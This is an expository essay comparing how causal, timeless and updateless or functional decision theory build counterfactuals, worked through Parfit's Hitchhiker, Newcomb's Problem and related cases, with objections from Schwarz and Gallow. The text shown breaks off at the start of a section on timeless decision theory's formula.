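# Counterfactual reasoning in updateless, timeless and causal decision theory

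## The hitchhiker's problem and the counterfactuals it calls for

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. Under most decision theories, the agent works out what would happen if it took each option, weighs the possible results by their probability and value, and takes the option that comes out highest. Since the agent takes only one option, most of the descriptions it compares are of things that never happen, and a theory needs a rule for constructing them. Philosophers call a description of what would happen if something were different a counterfactual. Causal, timeless and updateless decision theory construct their counterfactuals differently. The difference has no effect on most everyday choices, but it can matter a great deal when someone else acts on a prediction of what the agent will do. Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit,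 is one of the simplest such cases.

### The case and its numbers

A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers him a ride into town on condition that he withdraws $1,000 for her when they arrive. She cannot enforce the deal once they are there, but she is extraordinarily good at telling whether people mean what they promise, and she drives away from those who do not. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count death in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000, set the driver's accuracy at detecting lies at 99 per cent, and ask whether the hitchhiker should pay if he gets to town.

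Dollars in their paper stand for utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the agent with everything he cares about included. In the standard case, breaking a promise does not in itself reduce the hitchhiker's utility, and the puzzle is whether he still has a reason to pay. A commenter on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argued that there is no puzzle because people dislike breaking promises, so ordinary decision theory already has them paying. Many people would pay the driver out of gratitude or honour, and if breaking his word hurt the hitchhiker as much as losing $1,500, he would do better to pay the $1,000 even in town. But those payoffs differ from the standard case, so the objection doesn't resolve it.

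The problem arises only if the driver is 99 per cent accurate both about hitchhikers who would pay and about those who would refuse, so that the first have a 0.99 chance of a ride and the second a 0.01 chance. Overall accuracy of 99 per cent is not enough. If ninety-nine hitchhikers in a hundred would pay, a driver who believed everybody would be right ninety-nine times out of a hundred, but the one who meant to cheat her would still ride for free.

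| | Driver predicts payment and gives the ride | Driver predicts refusal and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker would pay in town | −$1,000 (probability 0.99) | −$1,000,000 (probability 0.01) |
| Hitchhiker would refuse in town | $0 (probability 0.01) | −$1,000,000 (probability 0.99) |

Each row of the table is a policy, a rule that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. An input is whatever data reach the agent, and an output is what he does in response. Only one input matters here, that of finding himself in town with the driver waiting for her money, so the hitchhiker has two policies to compare. The expected utility of a policy is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

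$$\text{Pay: } 0.99 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

$$\text{Refuse: } 0.01 \times 0 + 0.99 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -990{,}000$$

Before the driver decides, the policy of paying has an expected value $979,010 higher than refusing. Willingness to pay raises the chance of a ride by 98 percentage points, which is worth $980,000, and the expected fee is $990.

The driver does not have to be anywhere near this good. If *p* is the probability that she predicts correctly, whichever way the hitchhiker would act, paying is the better policy when

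$$-1{,}000\,p - 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) > -1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

and this holds once *p* exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent her verdict is a coin toss, and a willingness to pay costs $500 on average and buys nothing. At 51 per cent the payer is already ahead by $19,490. So the case for the paying policy does not depend on a fantastic mind-reader, only on stakes that are very large beside the fee.

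Once the hitchhiker is at the cash machine in town, he loses $1,000 if he pays and nothing if he walks away. Neither choice can put him back in the desert, so refusing is better by $1,000, whether the driver's predictions are right 60 per cent of the time or 99.9 per cent.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they lead to opposite choices. The hitchhiker cannot follow the first in the desert and the second in town. If he knows in the desert that he will later decide not to pay, he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will nearly always notice. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent who follows causal decision theory gets no ride, though on their figures about one such agent in a hundred would get one.

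### What Parfit wanted from the case

The original, in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is much milder. The narrator's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he promises the only other driver there a great reward for taking him home. If he fails to convince her, he faces a night in the desert, not death. The narrator is "transparent", meaning that his blush or tone of voice always gives him away, so the driver needs no special gift for detecting lies. Parfit gives no sums or probabilities. The thirst and the cash machine come from a retelling by Yudkowsky, which Academian and Heighn reproduce in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. In that version, the fee is $100 and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading fleeting facial expressions.

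Parfit was asking whether what he called the Self-interest Theory could defeat itself, not comparing decision theories. On this theory of rationality, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. The stranded motorist is "never self-denying", which means that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He makes no mistake in any single act, but he still spends the night in the desert because of the sort of person he is. Parfit calls a theory with this result indirectly self-defeating.

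Parfit argued that the motorist cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him home. The motorist knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

Parfit did not think this refuted the Self-interest Theory. On that theory, the motorist has every reason to make himself trustworthy if he can, because having that disposition would be better for him, but the later act of paying is still irrational.

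Causal decision theorists agree that the hitchhiker would do well to bind himself in advance to pay, if he could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Their argument is attractive but not decisive, because a causal theorist can answer that binding himself in the desert gets the hitchhiker the ride, while paying in town only loses him money, and that acts with such different effects may well differ in whether they are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves report that some causal theorists accept that a rational agent's later acts can differ from its plans in this way.

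The two sides disagree about what would happen if the hitchhiker refused to pay. One side says he would be in town with an extra $1,000, while the other says the driver would have predicted the refusal and the hitchhiker would never have reached town.

### Building a counterfactual

An agent needs to consider things that never happen in order to make choices. Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, illustrates this with a simulated world whose program fixes everything that will ever occur in it. An agent in this world stands between fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved one way and would fall if it moved the other, so it goes for the fruit. The fall was never going to happen, but the agent avoids the cliff because it has worked out what stepping that way would lead to. Drescher notes that formal accounts of this "would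 be if" relation already exist, including those of David Lewis and Judea Pearl, but he doubts that they are necessarily the right ones for making choices. He offers no formal account of his own in the talk.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the relation a place in the formula for expected utility:

$$\mathcal{EU}(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot \mathcal{U}(o_j)$$

Here *a* is an act, each *o* is a possible outcome, U is the utility of that outcome, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The term with the hooked arrow is the probability that *o* would occur if the agent, having observed *x*, did *a*. Much of the disagreement between decision theories is about how to interpret that arrow.

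One way to read the probability of an outcome if the agent does *a* is as an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given that the agent does *a*. Evidential decision theory reads it this way, so its agent picks the act that would be the best news about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares use two banknotes to show why a conditional probability and a counterfactual can differ. A sensible woman may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Given that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if, as things actually stand, she took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer.

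To handle such questions, theorists often use a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with probabilities. In the hitchhiker's graph, his way of making decisions has an arrow to the driver's prediction, because she reads it in his face, and another to whether he pays at the cash machine. The prediction has an arrow to the ride, and the ride and the payment both have arrows to how well he ends up. No arrow runs from the payment back to the prediction, even though the two agree 99 times in 100. To build a counterfactual on this graph, one has to say which variable to change and which others to recompute. Changing only the payment leaves the ride as it was, but changing a variable that affects both the payment and the prediction, such as his way of making decisions, may also change the ride.

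The calculation also depends on which probabilities it starts from. Updating means replacing one's earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. In the desert, the chance of a ride is 0.99 for a hitchhiker who would pay and 0.01 for one who would refuse. In town, the hitchhiker has observed that he got the ride, so after updating, its probability is 1 whatever he does next. This is why the driver's accuracy, which was worth nearly a million dollars in the first calculation, made no difference in the second. Careful reasoners normally update on new information, so a theory that omits this step here needs some explanation.

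The problem is harder when the driver never errs. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* describes such a case, in which a superbeing that predicts perfectly rescues only those who would afterwards give it one cent. The two never speak, so there is no promise to keep or break. With the standard payoffs and perfect prediction, paying gives −$1,000 and refusing gives −$1,000,000, so the comparison hardly changes from the desert, but it changes a great deal in town. If the driver is right 99 times in 100, one refuser in a hundred reaches the cash machine, so "I am in town and I refuse" is occasionally true, but if she is never wrong, no refuser gets there and the statement contradicts the description of the case.

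### Where the three theories came from

The theories grew out of an older puzzle, Newcomb's Problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A chooser may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky (2010) recounts in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the problem divided the field into evidential theorists, who take the closed box alone, and causal theorists, who take both. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, and no choice made now can change what is already in a box.

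Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher's book *Good and Real* (May 2006) with a version of Newcomb's Problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the chooser can see the million before deciding whether to leave the $1,000. They hold that this is the same as the hitchhiker's problem, because in both a predictor grants a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to those who will give up $1,000 once they plainly have the benefit. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the vivid desert and the thought of betraying a rescuer account for the difference. Drescher also writes of "acausal" links between means and ends, where a choice does not cause the thing wanted, but the thing wanted would have been absent had the choice been different. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* applies that idea directly to the hitchhiker.

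Wei Dai posted "Towards a New Decision Theory" on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page started by Issa Rice. The post described what was later named updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses the response to an input that is best according to the beliefs it held before receiving that input. In February 2010, Dai revised the theory so that the agent compares whole policies instead of picking its response to each input separately.

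Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory followed in 2010, published by the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation that its decision instantiates. Yudkowsky presents the theory as an extension of causal graphs that includes the results of computations, which an agent can be uncertain about. In 2017, he and Soares set out a related theory, functional decision theory, in which the agent intervenes on the output of its decision function. This intervention also changes everything that depends on that output, including a driver's prediction.

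## How causal decision theory changes the act and holds the past fixed

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) imagines his act as different, works out what that act would cause, and leaves everything else as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule with an operator called "do", which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

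Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* his causal graph, *x* what he has observed, and *V* the utility he ends up with. "Argmax" picks the act that makes the quantity after it largest. The expression do(ACT = *a*) stands for an operation on the graph, often called surgery. The agent sets the act to *a*, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes only the variables downstream, which are those that depend on the act through the arrows.

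### Surgery at the cash machine

The graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for Newcomb's Problem needs little change to fit the hitchhiker. It has two chains of arrows with the same start and the same end:

$$\text{Disposition} \to \text{Prediction} \to \text{Arrival} \to \text{Outcome}$$

$$\text{Disposition} \to \text{Act} \to \text{Outcome}$$

Disposition is whether the hitchhiker is the sort of person who would pay. The driver reads it correctly with probability 0.99, and she takes him to town only if she predicts that he will pay. Act is whether he pays when asked for the money, and it makes no difference to the outcome if he never reaches town.

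Suppose the hitchhiker is now in town. The driver gives rides only to people she expects to pay, so he can be certain from his arrival that she predicted he would pay. He may still be unsure whether he is a payer. If he used to give himself a 1 per cent chance of being one, and the driver reads people correctly 99 per cent of the time, reaching town raises that chance to 50 per cent, because a payer she reads correctly (0.01 × 0.99) is as likely as a refuser she misreads (0.99 × 0.01).

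To evaluate refusing, he cuts the arrow from Disposition to Act and sets Act to "refuse". Then he follows the arrows leading out of Act. There is only one, to Outcome, and an arrival in town followed by a refusal costs him nothing. To evaluate paying, he goes back to the original graph, makes the same cut and sets Act to "pay":

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{refuse}),\ \text{town}) = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{pay}),\ \text{town}) = -1{,}000$$

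Prediction keeps its value in both calculations because no chain of arrows leads from Act to it. The prediction and the act usually agree only because Disposition affects both, and the surgery removes its effect on the act. The driver's accuracy determines how closely Prediction follows Disposition, but once the hitchhiker knows that he has arrived and has cut the arrow into Act, the outcome no longer depends on that link. Refusing therefore leaves him $1,000 better off, however accurate she is.

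It may look as if he refuses only because he already has the ride. But he would rank the two acts the same way in the desert. Let *s* be his probability of getting to town. Surgery on the act leaves *s* alone, so

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{pay})) = -1{,}000\,s - 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-s)$$

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{refuse})) = -1{,}000{,}000\,(1-s)$$

and refusing is better by $1,000 × *s*. If he thinks a ride 99 per cent likely, that is $990, and learning that he has arrived adds the last $10. The refusal comes from cutting the arrow, not from the new information.

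Nor does it depend on Pearl's diagrams. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any version of the theory will agree if it treats the act as causally independent of the prediction. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, gives a version without a graph, in which the utility of an act *A* is

$$\mathcal{V}(A) = \sum_{w} C(w)\,\mathcal{D}_A(w)$$

where *C*(*w*) is the agent's credence that *w* is the actual world, and the other term is how desirable the result would be if he did *A* in that world. In every world where the driver has given the ride, refusing would cost the hitchhiker nothing and paying would cost him $1,000. He gets the same answer however he spreads his credence over those worlds.

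The result depends on which node the causal theorist sets. *Decision theory*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts an agent that sets its own action with one that sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between what it senses and what it does. In Newcomb's Problem, the first agent takes both boxes and the second takes one, because one-boxing innards would have caused the predictor to fill the box. In the hitchhiker's graph, the innards correspond to Disposition, which is upstream of Prediction. Setting Disposition in the desert, before the driver decides, gives −$10,990 for a payer and −$990,000 for a refuser, the same figures as for the two policies. Both agents use Pearl's method correctly. The causal theorist sets the Act node because the hitchhiker at the cash machine can still choose whether to pay, but can no longer change the face that the driver saw.

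### Binding oneself in the desert

Suppose that before the driver looks at him, the hitchhiker can sign an order that obliges his bank to pay her if he reaches town. This adds a node, Bond, to the graph, with arrows to Prediction and Act. When he sets Bond to "signed", he has to recompute the prediction, the arrival and the act as well as the outcome. If the driver reads bound hitchhikers as accurately as she reads willing ones, signing has an expected utility of −$10,990. If he does not sign, he knows he would refuse to pay, and his expected utility is −$990,000. A CDT agent therefore signs, and would give up any amount less than $979,010 for the chance.

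Once he is in town, paying brings him nothing, so he would give a lawyer any sum below $1,000 to cancel the order. He regrets that the bond still holds, but not that he signed it, because he knows that signing got him the ride. If the driver could have foreseen that he would find such a lawyer, the bond would have been useless to him.

The conflict is between these two comparisons:

$$\text{In the desert: } \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{sign})) - \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{not sign})) = 979{,}010$$

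$$\text{In town: } \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{pay}),\ \text{town}) - \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{refuse}),\ \text{town}) = -1{,}000$$

His utilities are the same at both times, and nothing in between surprises him. Even as he signs, he knows that he will want to walk away without paying if he gets to town. The comparisons do not contradict each other, because signing has an effect on the driver that paying lacks. But he prefers a plan that he would abandon if he were free to. This is called dynamic inconsistency. An agent with this problem needs a bank, or something like one, to ensure that the plan he prefers is carried out.

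Whether he signs depends on when he gets the offer. If someone brings him the order just after the driver has made up her mind, but before she tells him her decision, he will decline it, because signing could not change her choice and would cost him $1,000 if she has chosen to take him. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a general result of this kind from Arntzenius and from Soares and Fallenstein. Given the opportunity, an agent who follows CDT would change himself to stop using it in future dilemmas, but would keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way.

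They also use binding to answer an analogy that causal theorists often draw. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking to avoid cancer would be silly, since it does nothing about the lesion. Causal theorists say that leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's Problem is silly in the same way. But a causal agent would bind himself to take one box if he could do it before the prediction, and would see no point in binding himself not to smoke. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters to a choice. Causal theorists can accept this and explain the difference, since binding himself affects the prediction but not the lesion. The argument still leaves open what the agent should do once the prediction has been made.

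### The defence of refusing

The central argument for refusing to pay is that the ride is over and nothing the hitchhiker does at the cash machine can undo it. Gallow thinks that people resist this kind of reasoning because they mistake control over their beliefs for control over the world. His example is a choice between two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which always have the same contents. Yesterday somebody predicted the choice and put $100 in each box if the prediction was Lefty, or $10 in each if it was Righty. The chooser is certain that the prediction was correct. A causal theorist is indifferent between the boxes, because either would yield the same amount whatever they now contain. Taking Lefty is still tempting, because whoever takes Lefty finds $100.

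Gallow suggests considering such a choice from the viewpoint of a better-informed onlooker. An evidential theorist would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty, but a friend who could see $100 in both boxes would think he was wasting the money. The hitchhiker at the cash machine doesn't need a better-informed friend, because he already knows that he is in town and that the driver can't take him back. On this view, he has even less excuse for paying than the box-chooser has for paying extra for Lefty.

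Still, the onlooker isn't a neutral judge, because she values each act as the causal theorist does, by what it would bring about from now on. A friend who had stood beside the hitchhiker in the desert, while the driver studied his face, would have hoped he was the kind of person who would pay. Gallow himself expects that not everyone will draw the same lesson from the boxes as he does.

Causal theorists must also explain why people who reason correctly would die in the desert. Their answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to James Joyce, is that such cases reward irrationality. The driver gives the ride because she sees in the desert that the traveler is disposed to pay, and the ride is over by the time he does. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that people are sometimes better off being irrational. In his view, someone who would rather ruin himself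 than pay hush money is irrational, but blackmailers who know he won't pay will leave him alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine a predictor who enriches only those who always pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically, since the rule does badly nearly everywhere else. But they deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, and the same goes for the driver. She doesn't care how the hitchhiker reaches his decision, only whether he will pay, which anyone can do. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on his behaviour in that problem.

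Schwarz replies that a causal theorist won't accept that Newcomb's Problem is fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box, which the chooser can't control. The same reply applies to the hitchhiker, whose outcome at the cash machine depends partly on an arrival he can no longer influence. So whether the case is fair depends on whether the driver's earlier prediction counts as a response to the hitchhiker's behaviour, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

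Another objection is that a theory of rational choice should not advise people to stop following it. Causal theorists can answer, as Parfit did, that making oneself irrational is itself an act, and one that can have excellent effects. If a pill in the desert would make the hitchhiker keep his promises at any cost, CDT would recommend taking it. It doesn't follow that keeping the promise later is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and Joyce among the causal theorists who accept this inconsistency. They prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory would tell us to use. The dispute is partly about the word, but the two sides also disagree about whether the hitchhiker should pay the $1,000 once he has been rescued.

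### Which hitchhikers do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly from results. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats the driver's prediction as changing with the agent's output, so agents who follow it pay and therefore nearly always get the ride. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether anyone would hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter for fear that she might adopt the "correct" theory and do worse in life.

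Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, objects that the comparison depends on which hitchhikers one averages over. Suppose the driver meets 10,000 hitchhikers who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. She takes 9,900 of the payers and 100 of the refusers to town. Among all the hitchhikers she meets, payers lose an average of $10,990 and refusers lose an average of $990,000. Among those who get to the cash machine, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose nothing.

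Schwarz accepts that the average over everyone is worth considering. An engineer choosing a decision rule for a machine would want to know which situations the rule was likely to put it in. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he expects selfish causal agents generally to do better on that test. He admits that he cannot prove his test is the better one. Causal theorists could also be glad that the daughter follows FDT, just as they would be glad to see her sign the bond. Inferring from her good fortune that paying is rational requires assuming that an act is rational if the people disposed to do it do best, which causal theorists deny.

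Causal theorists' own argument from dominance has the same weakness. One act dominates another if it is better in some states of the world and worse in none. Refusing seems to dominate paying, because it saves the hitchhiker $1,000 if he is in town and costs him nothing if he is not. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this comparison holds the driver's prediction fixed while the act changes. If the prediction changes with the act, refusing does far worse. Causal theorists may be right to hold the prediction fixed, but they can't use dominance to show this, because their claim of dominance already assumes it.

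Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment that an agent should behave as though he had bound himself. This treats paying as though it had the effects of signing a bond, but in the causal graph only signing has an arrow to the prediction. They do show that relying on bonds has practical drawbacks. The hitchhiker has to anticipate meeting the driver, and he needs a bank and time to sign, while an agent who would pay anyway needs none of these. That is a good reason to want the disposition to pay, but a causal theorist can agree with it and still not pay.

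They also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. This argument counts against evidential decision theory. An evidential agent who could not tell whether he was in town would pay, since paying would be good evidence that he was. Once he sees that he is in town, he refuses. He would therefore benefit from arranging a blindfold before the driver looked at him. An agent who follows CDT refuses with or without the blindfold, so it would not get him a ride and he would pay nothing for it. At least in this case, the argument does not count against CDT.

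Schwarz's main complaint about FDT is that its advice is "insane". He imagines a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and the man is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this man *is* being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts, and his example is best read as a report of how strong the causal intuition is when paying costs so little.

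Schwarz's Procreation case is a stronger objection to FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, while a causal agent in his place stays childless and has a much better life. Unlike the hitchhiker, whose disposition helped get him the ride, the son had no effect on whether his father had him. A commenter objected that if every ancestor were certain to reason alike, the story would lead to a contradiction or an endless regress. Schwarz replied that he meant the resemblance to be only probable, and that he could not see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

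Schwarz also doubts that anyone needs a new decision theory to get the good results, since one could instead change what the agent cares about. A victim who follows CDT but is too proud to submit to blackmail will refuse to pay, and people who know him will not bother to try. Schwarz says that if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about others. Caring about others may well explain why people keep promises to their rescuers, but the hitchhiker in the standard case does not care about his rescuer, and Schwarz agrees that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

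Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT goes wrong even where nobody rewards a disposition. Their example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book lists the city where the man will be, based on a perfect prediction. Fleeing to Aleppo would cost the man $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to him. A causal agent holds the book's entry fixed. While he expects to stay, he thinks Death will be in Damascus, so he wants to flee. Once he expects to flee, he thinks Death will be in Aleppo, so he wants to stay. Under a procedure that Joyce endorses, he settles at a 50.05 per cent probability of staying, where the two options look equally good.

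Someone then offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that would give him a 50 per cent chance of escaping Death. He turns it down because he calculates that he already has about an even chance of survival in either city. Yet he is certain that without the coin he will die wherever he goes. This is harder to excuse than the hitchhiker's refusal, since the coin's benefit is still to come and he believes in it. Schwarz, however, says that most causal theorists do not agree that their theory gives the wrong answer in the cases like this that Yudkowsky and Soares cite.

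### What stays fixed if everything has a cause

Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal agents imagine the body doing something different while the decision function behind it stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. Schwarz denies this, saying that when causal theorists ask what would happen if someone took one box, they suppose that that person's decision function selected one box. But then something must have caused it to do so, and if the laws of nature are deterministic, it is hard to say what.

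This difficulty would exist even if nobody ever predicted anything. Suppose that the hitchhiker refuses, and consider what would have happened if he had paid. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, shows that four plausible claims about such a case cannot all be true:

- No law of nature would have been broken.
- The initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
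- Something that is in fact true would have been false.
- If two things would have been the case, then whatever must be true given both of them would have been the case too.

If the laws are deterministic, they and the initial conditions together determine everything that happens, including the refusal. So if both had stayed the same, the hitchhiker would still have refused, and the rest of history would have been the same too. This contradicts the claim that something would have been false.

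David Lewis gave up the claim about the laws. On his view, if the hitchhiker had paid, a small miracle would have occurred shortly beforehand. Cian Dorr gives up the claim about initial conditions, so on his view the past would have been slightly different all the way back. Neither view easily justifies paying the driver. Lewis allows the past to differ only shortly before the payment, and the differences in Dorr's past can be microscopic, so a fallible driver could have seen the same face and made the same prediction.

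Both views do cause trouble for CDT when someone bets on the laws or on the past. Gallow adapts two bets from Arif Ahmed to show how. In one of them, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $10 | $0 |
| Miracle bet | $1 | $11 |

The agent should obviously take the safe bet and collect $10. But suppose Lewis is right. If the agent takes the safe bet, he wins $10, but had he taken the miracle bet, a miracle would have occurred and he would have won $11. If he takes the miracle bet, he wins $1, but had he taken the safe bet, a miracle would have occurred and he would have won nothing. Either way, the miracle bet looks better by $1, so a causal agent who accepts Lewis's counterfactuals will take it. A bet on the initial conditions with the same payoffs raises the same problem for Dorr.

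Gallow prefers to hold both the laws and the initial conditions fixed. He evaluates a counterfactual in a causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how some of them influence others. For the bet on a miracle, the model needs only the agent's choice, whether there is a miracle, and the winnings. The choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so when Gallow changes the choice, "no miracle" stays fixed and the safe bet comes out $9 ahead. The model for the bet on the past works the same way. This procedure closely resembles the surgery at the cash machine, and it leaves the driver's prediction unchanged.

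Gallow holds fixed whatever the act doesn't influence, which need not be the whole past. *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a child on Christmas Eve who may put a sticker on his own present or on his sister's. One present contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle, whose visions of the future are caused by the events she foresees, announces that the present with the sticker will turn out to hold the toy. Suppose that the child's own present holds the toy and that he puts the sticker on it. If he had put the sticker on his sister's present and the oracle's announcement had still been true, the toy would have had to be in his sister's present instead. Gallow rejects this reasoning because the choice of where to put the sticker doesn't affect where the toy is. The toy stays in the child's own present, but the oracle's announcement may have to change, even though it came before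 the choice. The driver differs from this oracle because her prediction is caused by what she sees in the hitchhiker's face, not by the later payment.

To keep both the laws and the initial conditions, Gallow has to reject the fourth claim, that if two things would have been the case, anything that follows from them together would have been the case too. His reason is that a correct model can contain only variables that could each take any of their values independently of the others. Setting the initial conditions and ruling out miracles fixes the agent's choice, so no correct model contains variables for all three. His theory therefore gives no answer as to whether, if the agent had chosen differently, either the initial conditions would have been different or a miracle would have happened.

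Because of this gap, Gallow's theory does not settle which of these two bets a causal agent should take. The safe bet pays $10 if there are no miracles *and* the initial conditions are what the agent takes them to be. The alternative pays $11 if either of these fails and $1 otherwise. Gallow argues that this is no counterexample to CDT, because it is unclear which choice is best. Not everyone will share that uncertainty, since the agent is just as sure of his $10 here as he was in the two separate bets.

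## How timeless decision theory changes the output of a computation

A causal theorist at the cash machine supposes a different act but holds the driver's prediction fixed, because no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. Timeless decision theory (TDT) also uses graph surgery, but applies it to a variable that ordinary causal graphs do not contain, the answer to the calculation that the agent identifies with his decision. He supposes that the answer is "pay", then "refuse", and each time recomputes whatever depends on it. The driver's prediction depends on the answer, so it changes with the act.

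### A node for an answer nobody has worked out

Yudkowsky uses an example of two pocket calculators to argue for the extra variable. One is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose a woman has inspected each machine down to its transistors but has not done the multiplication. A trustworthy friend tells her that the result is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each figure a probability of one half, and she is almost certain that both screens will show the same figure.

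She cannot represent both beliefs in a graph of purely physical causes. The calculators have a common cause, the factory that made them, but under the rules for causal graphs, once she knows the state of every common cause, seeing one screen gives her no further information about the other. She has already inspected everything physical that the machines share, so she would have to treat the screens like two separate coin tosses. A ticket that paid $100 if Mongolia showed 669,186 and Neptune showed 669,168 would then be worth $25 to her, although nobody who trusted the machines would pay even ten cents for it.

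Yudkowsky's solution is to add a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. Nobody observes this node directly, but the woman can learn its value by looking at a screen or multiplying on paper. The node represents something she doesn't know, and it behaves like a cause in her reasoning. Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that calculations exist outside the physical world and act on it.

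He treats decisions in the same way. An algorithm, such as "multiply by three", gives different outputs for different inputs, while a computation, such as 678 × 987, has every input filled in and so always has the same answer. The hitchhiker's decision is a computation in this sense. It applies his way of choosing, with his beliefs and aims filled in, to the input that he is in town and the driver is waiting for her money. It has one answer, which he doesn't know until he has finished deciding.

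In a timeless decision diagram of his case, a node for that answer replaces Disposition:

$$\text{Output} \to \text{Prediction} \to \text{Arrival} \to \text{Outcome}$$

$$\text{Output} \to \text{Act} \to \text{Outcome}$$

In the desert, the hitchhiker works out what he would do at the cash machine in town, and the driver reads the conclusion in his face. The hitchhiker has done the same calculation in advance, much as the calculator on Neptune repeats the one in Mongolia, so no signal has to travel back from the cash machine to the desert. A predictor doesn't need to repeat every step of the calculation. In Yudkowsky's example, the young Gauss is told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and sees that the answer is 5,050 without doing the additions one by one.

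The driver is sometimes wrong, so Output does not fully determine her prediction. For such cases, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and gives it a probability, here 0.99. He calls his reasoning on this point "somewhat ad-hoc" because it is not obvious that networks of this kind suit uncertainty about mathematics.

A 99 per cent correlation would not by itself justify the arrow from Output to Prediction. Suppose that a gene made people both blush and break promises, and that the driver looked only for the blush. She might still be right 99 times in 100, but a different decision at the cash machine would not have changed the blush, so the arrow would be a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction between Newcomb's predictor, who reasons about what the agent will do, and the smoking lesion, which does not. Their agent therefore takes one box but is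 willing to smoke.

### The formula and Newcomb's Problem

The rule for choosing appeared in an article that began as a reply to Drescher. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, wrote it as

$$\underset{A}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{O} \text{Utility}(O)\cdot P(\text{this computation yields } A \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow O \mid \text{rest of universe})$$

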